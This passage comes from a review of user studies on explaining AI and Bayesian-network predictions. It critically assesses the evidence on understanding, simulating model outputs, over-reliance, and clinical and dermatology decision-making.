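Kyrimi and colleagues tested their three-level explanation with 16 clinicians, using ten real trauma cases. The clinicians first judged each patient's risk of a clotting disorder unaided, ranked the information by importance and said what they would do next. They then saw each case again with the model's prediction and, for half of the cases, an explanation. Two matched groups got explanations for opposite halves, so each case was seen by some clinicians with an explanation and by others without.

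Explanations didn't make the clinicians trust the predictions more (p = 0.82) or change the next steps they planned. The clinicians judged the risk to be higher with an explanation for patients who had the disorder, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was one of several tests. They rated 65% of the explanations at least 5 out of 7 for clarity. In 71% of the unaided judgments, the explanation contained at least half of the factors the clinician had named, though the researchers didn't penalize explanations for including factors the clinician hadn't named.

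The researchers used only cases that the model got right, and the predictions nearly always agreed with what the clinicians expected. The explanations therefore had little to correct, and the study could not show whether a persuasive explanation would have led a doctor to accept a wrong prediction. The same doubt applies to a thesis by Orlowska, in which ten clinicians in Pavia generally trusted explanations of a COVID-19 model. The compliance rate was 86%, but people can follow advice without understanding it.

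In *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?*, Butz, Schulz and colleagues (2021) tested four explanation methods on 20 people from various professions, eight of whom had never heard of Bayesian networks. They used a network about a homicide so that nobody would need medical knowledge. One method drew a tree of arguments, another presented competing stories of the crime, and a third described the most probable explanation in sentences. They presented the fourth, the earlier version of Kyrimi's method, as a table. Participants explained each one in their own words, and two researchers coded whether the person felt able to reach a conclusion, correct or not.

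Twelve people reached a conclusion without doubts from the stories, and 13 could not reach a conclusion from the table. More people said they got the most insight from the network diagram itself (11) than from any of the four explanations. The stories had an advantage because the homicide network came from the paper that introduced the story method. The full article on the survey, *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), also reports perceived understanding.

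Sevilla and colleagues compared their factor arguments, which describe the paths that evidence takes through the network, with Kyrimi's method and with a plain statement of how the probability had changed. They recruited 25 people from their own professional network in computing and engineering, without saying which method was theirs, and excluded four who had misunderstood the task or rushed it. Each person saw two of three cases from the ASIA network and rated every explanation from 1 to 5:

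| Explanation | Easy to follow | Helped me understand | Times chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor arguments | 3.83 | 4.10 | 27 |
| Kyrimi's method | 2.93 | 3.15 | 5 |
| Change in probability only | 3.63 | 3.24 | 9 |

The paper's significance test assumes the 41 choices were independent, but they came from only 21 people, so it overstates the evidence. The lead is still so large that these people very probably did prefer factor arguments. But the "helped me understand" ratings are self-reported, and nobody checked whether a person who gave a 5 could say which way a finding had moved the probability.

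Babakov and colleagues showed factor arguments to 124 members of the public, each of whom saw one of two car-insurance cases. In one case, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment cost about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants first saw only the result and rated whether it was clear, was well justified and needed an explanation. They then saw the explanation and rated whether it was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust. Most ratings were high both times.

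The paper's design can't show that explanations significantly improved understanding and trust, as it concludes. The questions before and after the explanation were different, so a gain can't be calculated, and no control group saw the prediction twice without an explanation. The analysis also covered only 88 participants. Most of the others had scored below 4 out of 5 on a quiz about the basics, so the ratings come from people who had already understood the introduction.

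The quiz results are better evidence of understanding than the ratings. After a tutorial, 85% of participants knew that evidence can travel against the direction of the arrows, but only 65% could identify an example of a variable in the network. Wrong answers included an arrow and "the probability that a patient has lung cancer".

### A test with right and wrong answers

Nyberg and colleagues used two small invented networks. One is about Dermascare, a skin condition that people may get from visiting Podunk Beach or using Dunkalot sunscreen. Visitors to the beach are also more likely to use the sunscreen. Dermascare can cause bruising and peeling, and a genetic mutation can also cause peeling. The other is about the social behaviour of rats. Each network had two versions with different correct answers, so that people couldn't succeed by common sense alone.

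The participants were English speakers recruited in the UK, most of whom had little or no experience with Bayesian networks. Another 55 people had dropped out, run out of time or scored below half on a tutorial. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four interfaces: a plain one with the graph and its probabilities, or the same one with added text, added colours and animations, or both. Participants trained on their interface, then answered 40 multiple-choice questions, with a bonus of 25p for each correct answer.

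The researchers measured each finding's contribution by removing that finding alone and seeing how many percentage points the probability changed. They measured a path's contribution by comparing the finding's effect with and without the path's arrows. In one version of the skin network, using the sunscreen raised the probability of Dermascare by 28 points. The path through the beach added 32 points, because someone who uses the sunscreen has probably been to the beach, and the direct arrow subtracted 4. The explanations presented these amounts as phrases such as "greatly increases" in the text and as shades of colour in the pictures.

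The table shows how much each addition improved on the plain interface:

| What the question required | Questions | Text | Pictures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much one finding changes the probability | 11 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How one finding changes the effect of another | 7 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| How much a path contributes | 6 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| A path and a further inference | 3 | No significant gain | No significant gain | No significant gain |

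The numbers are odds ratios, so 13.5 means that the odds of a correct answer were 13.5 times as high as with the plain interface. An odds ratio of 13.5 would raise a 30% chance of answering correctly to 85%, and one of 2.7 would raise it to 53%. The significant gains averaged between 0.21 and 0.51 marks per question. The other 13 questions were controls that people could answer from the story and the graph, and no group did significantly better on them than the group with the plain interface.

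These gains are large, but much of the improvement probably came from having the answer on the screen. For example, one question was which finding would most increase the probability of Dermascare, and the text listed the findings in order of their contributions. People with the plain interface had little besides the story and the graph to work from, because the researchers had removed the usual option to enter findings and see the probabilities change. The test shows that people can find and read this information when an interface provides it. In the homicide survey, 13 of the 20 people said they could not do this with the table.

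The questions in the last row of the table test a skill closer to what a doctor needs when a new result arrives. In one of them, participants had to say what would happen if they also learned that the person had eaten an ice cream sold mainly at the beach. The explanation didn't mention ice cream, so they had to work out that it made a visit to the beach more likely, and then combine this with what they had read about the path from the beach to Dermascare. None of the explanations helped significantly. There were only three such questions, so the study could have missed a moderate gain. Nyberg and colleagues think the training was too short.

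The evidence for combining text and pictures is weaker than the evidence for providing either one. Adding text to the pictures clearly helped with questions about single findings (p = 0.007). The paper also reports that text and pictures together were significantly better than text alone on path questions, but its detailed results give p = 0.075. The other six planned comparisons showed no significant difference. Pictures may have been at a disadvantage because all the questions were in words and the group with only pictures had scored lowest on a test of spatial reasoning. Adjusting for those scores did not change the conclusions.

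Participants also rated their interface's usability. The plain one averaged 50 out of 100, and the others 57 to 60. People with higher marks tended to give higher ratings, even though nobody had told them their marks. The correlation was 0.41, so marks account for only about a sixth of the variation in ratings. If this holds elsewhere, the popularity of factor arguments is weak evidence that people understood them.

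Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also scored answers, on a much smaller scale. They randomly chose ten machine-learning practitioners from 41 who had answered a survey. On average, the ten rated their familiarity with weight of evidence at 0.9 out of 7. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the practitioners used a tool that showed weights to explain how a model had sorted news articles into six categories. They thought aloud while using it, and the researchers compared their answers with a prepared key.

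Seven of the ten practitioners correctly answered questions about why the model had ruled out certain categories. Two got some questions wrong because they confused a negative weight with a negative value of the factor. For example, an article's negative sentiment score could still have a positive weight for "Business". People who spent longer on the tutorial tended to do better. The interviews show that trained practitioners can use weights of evidence, but they didn't include another tool for comparison, so they don't show that weights work better than SHAP or no explanation.

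### When one cause explains another away

If a patient has confirmed cancer, learning that they were exposed to high pollution should make it seem less likely that they smoke. Psychologists have generally found that people lower such estimates too little. In Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann's 2017 experiments, people were often biased towards treating the presence of one cause as a sign that the other was present too. The errors were larger when people read a description of the causal relationships than when they saw examples of individual cases, which is discouraging for written explanations.

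Nyberg and colleagues' interface breaks this kind of inference into steps. It first shows how much peeling would raise the probability of Dermascare if nobody knew about the mutation. It then adds the mutation, which could account for the peeling by itself, and finally shows what peeling still contributes. All three kinds of explanation helped with these questions, but less than with the other two types they helped with. A typical question asked what effect peeling would have if nobody knew about the mutation, which is what the first step shows, so the result doesn't establish whether people would reason correctly about a new pair of causes.

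Babakov and colleagues left this kind of inference out of their tutorial because they thought it might be too difficult for the public, although both of their cases involved it. In the second case, medical costs were high, repair costs were low and the car was very sturdy. They describe the sturdiness and the low repair costs together as evidence against a severe accident. That may be right on balance, but the sturdiness should weaken the evidence from the repair costs, because a sturdy car can have little damage even after a severe accident. Many participants said they found it hard to reconcile the conflicting facts, which the tutorial had not prepared them to do.

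### Which changes people want to hear about

Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Counterfactual Explanations from Bayesian Networks*, asked people to choose between two statements about how an unwelcome outcome could have been avoided, such as "you had less stomach acid" and "you ate a banana" for heartburn. Stomach acid is a direct cause of heartburn, while eating a banana is a factor further back in the causal chain that a person can control. Of the 54 people who responded, 49 gave usable answers to 13 questions about heartburn, a car accident and a loan. They also rated how easily they could change each factor, so the researchers could use each person's own view of what was actionable.

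| Scenario | Chose the more actionable change | Chose the change more likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 70% | 44% |
| Car accident | 64% | 66% |
| Loan | 57% | 87% |

People preferred the more actionable change in 402 of 637 answers, although the result for the loan was not quite significant. They had no consistent preference for short causal chains, which counts against a common assumption in explanation methods, including BANTER.

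The questionnaire measured what people found useful, which can differ from what would help them. In the heartburn example, more than half of the choices were for the change that was less likely to work, according to the network. The breathless smoker would probably also rather hear about smoking than about the X-ray, although a negative X-ray lowers the probability further.

Small differences in wording also affect how people understand such statements. Butz and colleagues describe experiments by Rips and Edwards on simple machines in which component A makes component B operate. When people heard that B was not operating, they tended to infer that A was not operating either. When they heard that somebody had *prevented* B from operating, they tended to think that A would still operate. A sentence such as "if the X-ray had been negative" is similarly ambiguous, because a reader could imagine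 a healthy lung or just a different film.

### Words, pictures and detail

In Nyberg and colleagues' test, the group given both text and pictures had the highest odds ratio for each type of question on which explanations helped, though its lead over the other groups was not always significant. Comments in the other studies also suggest that combining text with visual elements helps. Kyrimi's clinicians suggested colour coding, and most of Sevilla's participants found the diagrams very helpful. Some of Babakov's participants said the written text helped their understanding most, although they also liked the diagrams.

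Text and pictures can also seem to contradict each other. Babakov's text followed one path at a time and described one of them as "weakly" raising the likelihood of severe damage. The diagram showed the probabilities after all the evidence, including the rise from 12.8% to 55.3%. Both were correct, but the mismatch confused several participants. Nyberg's animations may avoid this problem because they highlight the arrows in the order the text describes them and show how the probabilities change along the way, but the experiment did not test this feature separately.

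People disagreed about how much detail they wanted. The clinicians liked Kyrimi's short first level but found the third too wordy, and they didn't understand labels such as "partially support". Some of Sevilla's participants thought factor arguments gave too many steps, while others found the steps useful. Many complaints in the homicide survey by Butz and colleagues were about missing instructions. Participants asked nine times what the percentages meant and seven times about the arrows or how the pictures had been made.

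Leaving out evidence also confuses some people. Some of Sevilla's participants didn't understand why Kyrimi's method had left out part of the evidence, as it would leave out our patient's breathlessness. Some of Babakov's wondered why a path included one fact and not another. A short explanation should probably include a notice that something has been left out and a way for the reader to request it. Similarly, the practitioners who used weights of evidence switched between grouped and individual factors, and their most common request was for a more interactive tool.

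Babakov's participants also wanted to change the evidence and see the result. Ordinary software for Bayesian networks already allows this, but none of these studies compared it with a written explanation. Nyberg's plain interface would probably have done better if it had kept this option. The option might matter even more in large networks, where describing every arrow on every path would take too long.

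### Where the probability starts

Seven of the ten practitioners in Alvarez-Melis and colleagues' study struggled with base rates. They spent a third of their tutorial time on base rates, and most ended up ignoring them or using them incorrectly. They still correctly answered later questions for which base rates mattered. The researchers suggest the practitioners may have relied on the class probabilities the tool displayed. If so, it may be more useful to show people the result of combining the base rate with the evidence than to teach them how to combine the two.

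Readers without that training were unsure what the starting probability referred to. Four people in the homicide survey didn't understand the "average scenario" used for comparison in the table. In the insurance study, the network began with a 73% probability of no damage, and some participants asked how this could be the default when an accident would almost certainly cause at least minor damage. The base rate probably also covers cars that have had no accident. Anyone writing an explanation should therefore say which group its base rate describes.

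Even the phrase "percent increase" can mean either a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. In Kyrimi and colleagues' trauma example, the 14% increase in risk is relative, from about 9.6% to 11%. When Sevilla and colleagues reproduced the method for their comparison, they described a rise of 25.7 percentage points, from 55.0% to 80.7%, as a 25.7% increase. A reader who took that increase as relative would calculate a starting probability of 64%. Stating both probabilities avoids the problem. When Sevilla's participants chose which explanations to combine, 19 of 36 votes went to factor arguments together with the plain statement of the probability before and after.

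People's sense of what makes a good explanation may also contribute to base-rate neglect. *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments* (Pacer, Williams and colleagues, 2013) compared four formal rules for choosing the best explanation of an event in a Bayesian network. In one story, a fever requires two proteins. One invented disease produces both proteins, while other diseases produce both only when they occur together. Participants learned how common each disease was. In the first experiment, 109 participants gave their own explanation of an event, and in the second, people rated explanations that the researchers supplied.

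The two rules that rank explanations by their probability matched people's judgments less well than the other two. Of those other two, the first ranks hypotheses by how much more probable they make the observations than their rivals do, and the second ranks causes by their influence on the event. For the breathless smoker, "no cancer" is more probable, at 75.6%, but cancer makes the positive X-ray and the breathlessness 9.75 times as probable as they would be without it. The first rule therefore ranks cancer as the better explanation, and a reader could easily mistake it for the more likely diagnosis.

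Since the 1990s, psychologists have found that people handle base rates better when they see counts of people instead of percentages. For this patient, the explanation could read "562 of 2,304 similar patients have cancer." None of the researchers who tested these explanations compared counts with percentages.

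## Do explanations help people predict a model and decide better?

The people in Nyberg and colleagues' experiment could find and read what an explanation displayed, but a doctor needs to do more with it. The doctor needs to predict the model, for example by saying what probability the network would give the next patient. The doctor also needs to rely on the model when it is right, overrule it when it is wrong, and make good decisions, such as whether to refer the breathless smoker.

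People can be good at predicting a model and bad at making decisions with it, or the reverse. A doctor who knows that naive Bayes counts the clerk's duplicate X-ray twice can predict its answer of 59% and also knows not to trust it. But a doctor who can predict every output of the Cancer network may still make poor referrals by choosing a bad threshold.

A single patient's outcome can't show whether a predicted probability of 24.4% was right. Most experiments avoid this problem by using models that output a class or a measurement, so researchers can mark each prediction as right or wrong.

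### Forward simulation

In *forward simulation*, people predict a model's output for a case after seeing explanations of its behavior. In *counterfactual simulation*, they see a case with its output and explanation, then predict the output for a changed version. For example, a doctor could see why the network gave the breathless smoker 24.4%, then predict its output for the same patient without breathlessness. A doctor who simply subtracted the weight of evidence for breathlessness would predict 12.9% instead of the correct 6.9%, because subtracting it treats breathlessness as unknown rather than absent.

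These tests are easy to spoil. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees it for the test case can copy the answer. People who know the subject can also guess the true outcome, which usually matches the output of a good model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed an experiment to prevent both. Their forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
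2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the new cases a second time.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether movie reviews were positive, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each model was wrong on half of the test cases, so guessing the true outcome would not help participants predict its output.

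Hase and Bansal tested LIME, Anchors and two further kinds of explanation. The *prototype* method shows a similar example that the model uses for comparison, and the *decision boundary* method shows a series of small edits that reverses the prediction. A fifth version combined all four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people had seen explanations. The first two columns group the answers by data, and the last two group the same answers by type of test:

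| Explanation | Movie reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy before* | *62.7%* | *70.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant, those for LIME on income records and for prototypes in the counterfactual test. Both have a margin of error of nearly 9 points, and with 20 comparisons we would expect about one to look significant by chance. Everyone also answered the same questions twice, and no group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the improvement could come from practice. The experiment is therefore fairly weak evidence that any of the methods helped.

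Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. For the movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct answer, so the ratings might not predict the benefit at all. The combined explanations were among the best rated but led to no significant improvement.

One failure shows why a true explanation may not help. The model judged a review of a "bittersweet" film to be positive, and Anchors identified that word alone as sufficient for the prediction. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet", the prediction became negative. The Anchors rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave no information about the changed review. Even with explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

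### SHAP against LIME

Researchers test SHAP and LIME on people more often than any other methods. Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, reviewed 79 user studies, of which 33 included SHAP and 30 included LIME. (Only one included people who reported impaired sight, although both methods usually present their results as charts.)

In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) gave LIME explanations to 24 people and SHAP explanations to 22, all with a technical background. The explanations covered a neural network that sorted Boston homes into three price classes using five factors. The researchers labeled the factors F1 to F5 instead of naming them, because people in a trial run had relied on what they already knew about factors such as crime. Participants studied three explained examples,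 then answered questions about two homes that the model had put in the wrong class.

The average scores were 6.38 for LIME and 5.64 for SHAP, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.58). People predicted the model's class correctly in 42% of answers with LIME and 34% with SHAP. Guessing among three classes would give 33%, but the researchers had deliberately chosen homes on which the model failed.

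Participants then saw explanations of misclassified and counterfactual examples and answered the same questions again. They predicted the class correctly in 65% of answers with LIME and 52% with SHAP. LIME's average score was now significantly higher than SHAP's (p = 0.029), but the difference in correct predictions was not significant. Nobody saw the extra examples without explanations, so the examples alone could have caused much of the improvement.

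Some of the difficulty with SHAP came from its charts. Their scale changed from case to case, so a factor with a small contribution could still get a long bar, and several participants mistook such factors for important ones. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) also suggests that presentation matters more than the method. Members of the public and medical students said they better understood and trusted explanations based on removing one factor at a time than SHAP explanations. After the researchers accounted for format, the only remaining difference was between text explanations of one-at-a-time removal and SHAP charts.

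### Explaining a model's mistakes

*Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2020) explains large errors in sales forecasts for a Dutch retailer. For each of the five most important factors, its method shows the store's actual value and the range that would have led to a reasonable forecast. In one example, a store had spent 18,161 on advertising, and the range for a reasonable forecast was 8,290 to 15,322. The method works only in hindsight, because the forecast's error can't be measured until the real sales figure is known.

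Of the 75 participants, 44 saw explanations and 31 did not. Those with explanations could usually tell whether a forecast would have a large error (84% correct on each of two questions) and how to change the factors to avoid one (75%). They could see the explanation for the test case, so they could probably answer by checking which values were out of range. The other group didn't get these questions because people in a trial run had found them confusing without explanations, so we can't say how much the explanations improved accuracy.

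People who saw explanations agreed more strongly that they understood why the model made large errors, but they did not trust the model significantly more or support using it more. This seems reasonable, since learning why one forecast failed doesn't make the next one more accurate.

The explanations could also lead people to neglect base rates. All five factors were out of range for 48% of the large errors and 24% of the reasonable forecasts, but only 4% of forecasts had large errors. In 10,000 forecasts, we would therefore expect all five factors to be out of range for 192 large errors and 2,304 reasonable forecasts. Someone who expected a large error whenever all five were out of range would be wrong 92% of the time.

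### How correct an explanation has to be

These researchers used real explanation methods, so they could not control how faithful each explanation was. Baer and colleagues did control it. They showed 200 people line charts that a made-up AI had supposedly sorted into class A or class B. Each line was a random walk with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added at a random place. The random walk had peaks and valleys of its own, so people needed an explanation to know which one determined the class.

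The explanation was a highlight over part of the line. One group saw it in the right place, and for the others the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlight was in the right place. Participants practiced on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Correctness of explanation | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Could name the right pattern |
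|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were fully correct. At 85%, accuracy was an estimated 6.6 points lower than at 100%, but the comparison was inconclusive because the data were consistent with anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

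The researchers could rule out a further drop in accuracy of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%, and they suggest that understanding fails below some threshold instead of declining steadily. But people in the 70% group were only 4.4 points above guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A steady decline that stops at guessing would produce similar results.

The averages also don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 charts right, while many others scored close to chance. No one in the 70% and 55% groups got more than 15 right. Accurate predictions didn't always come with an accurate description of the rule. Of the 23 high scorers, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlight, not the line beneath it.

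People were poor judges of their own understanding. In the 70% group, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the 100% group, whose explanations were all correct. People's ratings were weakly to moderately correlated with their accuracy in the 100% group (0.28 to 0.43) and mostly unrelated to it in the other groups.

Because the task was artificial, participants couldn't use outside knowledge, and the groups differed only in where the highlight lay, so the differences in accuracy must come from the explanations or from chance. But the results are harder to apply to explanations of probabilities, because participants never saw a probability, a base rate or a contribution with a size and a sign. An explanation of the breathless smoker's 24.4% could give smoking the wrong sign, exaggerate the X-ray or leave out the breathlessness, and it isn't clear which of these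 would make it "70% correct". Unlike the participants, a doctor might also know enough to notice that a negative score for smoking looks odd.

Every group received an explanation, so we also can't tell whether the poor explanations misled people or just failed to help. The imaginary AI was never wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether people rely on a model too much.

### The same accuracy with more wrong predictions accepted

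*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting an AI system's incorrect output, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. *Under-reliance* is rejecting good advice.

Average accuracy can hide a change from one to the other. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, the choice is yes or no, and a doctor who rejects the model's answer picks the other one:

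| What the doctor sees | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80 |
| Prediction and explanation | 78 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 80 |

The explanation makes the doctor accept 50% more wrong predictions, but the number of correct decisions stays the same. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that explanations made people follow the AI more, largely because they accepted more of its wrong predictions, and that overall accuracy did not change.

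People can also rely on a model too little. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would have done better by always accepting its answer. Adding an explanation did not improve accuracy further, but it raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81.

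### Clinicians with and without explanations

A direct test would show clinicians a predicted risk with and without its leading factors, both for patients the model gets right and for patients it gets wrong. Such tests are rare. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of sepsis models, lists 64 studies that explained their models' predictions, most often with SHAP, but few of them linked the explanations to treatment decisions or clinicians' behavior.

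*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* reports how 63 surgeons and physicians responded to a model's advice about ordering blood products before surgery. They accepted the advice more often with a clinical explanation than with the result alone or with SHAP values added. But the researchers measured acceptance, not accuracy, and accepting advice more often improves decisions only when the advice is good.

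Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested a tool that shows a patient's changing risk along with the most influential factors. Sixteen kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians used both the tool and a baseline. Their accuracy was about the same with both, but they reported a lower mental workload (p = 0.023) and more confidence (p = 0.018) with the tool. Total time did not differ significantly, though senior clinicians took slightly longer with the tool and examined the data more actively. The tool also includes a written recommendation and comparisons with other patients, so these effects may not come from the list of factors.

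*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanations compared parts of the image with parts of training images.

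| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Time per image | | 17.2 seconds | 19.6 seconds |

Here, appropriate reliance means relying on the model when its estimate was better than the clinician's and not when it was worse. The prediction clearly helped, but none of the differences between the last two columns is significant. With ten clinicians, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The clinicians also completed the stages in the same order, so practice could have improved their results in the final stage. The model's average error was 9.4 days. When clinicians had explanations, they under-relied on the model more than twice as often as they over-relied on it.

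Clinicians differed in how they responded to the explanations. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who said the explanations had helped tended to be those who had improved, which was not true of the students in Hase and Bansal's experiment.

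### When explanations make errors more convincing

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a larger experiment on skin conditions. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without an AI that was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Some saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with judging alone, in percentage points:

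| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations helped most overall because the AI was right five times out of six, but they did the most harm when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, the written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. Counting correct answers also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but most of the improvement with AI came from recognizing harmless moles, which matters less than catching a melanoma.

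The same paper reports an experiment with 153 primary care physicians, who benefited from the AI even when it was wrong. Nature Medicine published the research in August 2026, and HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Their task was harder because they had to name the disease themselves, and without AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice could therefore change few correct answers to incorrect ones, so the physicians' resistance to it may be partly due to the task.

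Written explanations sometimes help people more than a bare answer does. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. They were 12.2% more accurate than radiologists without AI, and also more accurate than those given a diagnosis with no explanation. In an earlier X-ray experiment, 106 radiologists and 117 other physicians were more accurate when advice came with a mark on the image, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. Nicolson and colleagues note that only the non-specialists improved significantly.

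One likely difference is whether readers could check the explanation. A physician can look at the marked part of an X-ray and see whether anything is there. The language model in the skin experiment rarely invented features, but it often cited vague ones. It cited the mismatch between the two halves of a harmless mole that the AI had classified as melanoma, which was plausible to people who didn't know how much asymmetry is normal. Expertise doesn't fully protect readers, though. Nicolson and colleagues also cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions worse.

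In Xu and colleagues' experiments, when the AI was wrong, both the public and the physicians did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own judgment. Asking people to commit to an answer first is a simple safeguard, but it takes extra time and doesn't help them recognize which predictions are wrong.

To help with that, the explanation has to show something that differs between good and bad predictions. About three in four patients like the breathless smoker have no cancer, but the network gives them the same three weights as the patients who do, so a doctor can't use the explanation to tell the two groups apart. If the clerk has entered the X-ray twice, however, a faithful explanation lists it twice, and an attentive doctor could see why the 59% is too high. None of these experiments tested the two kinds of error separately. Baer and colleagues propose varying the correctness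 of the model and of the explanation independently, which would show whether people notice a model's faulty reasoning when the explanation describes it accurately.
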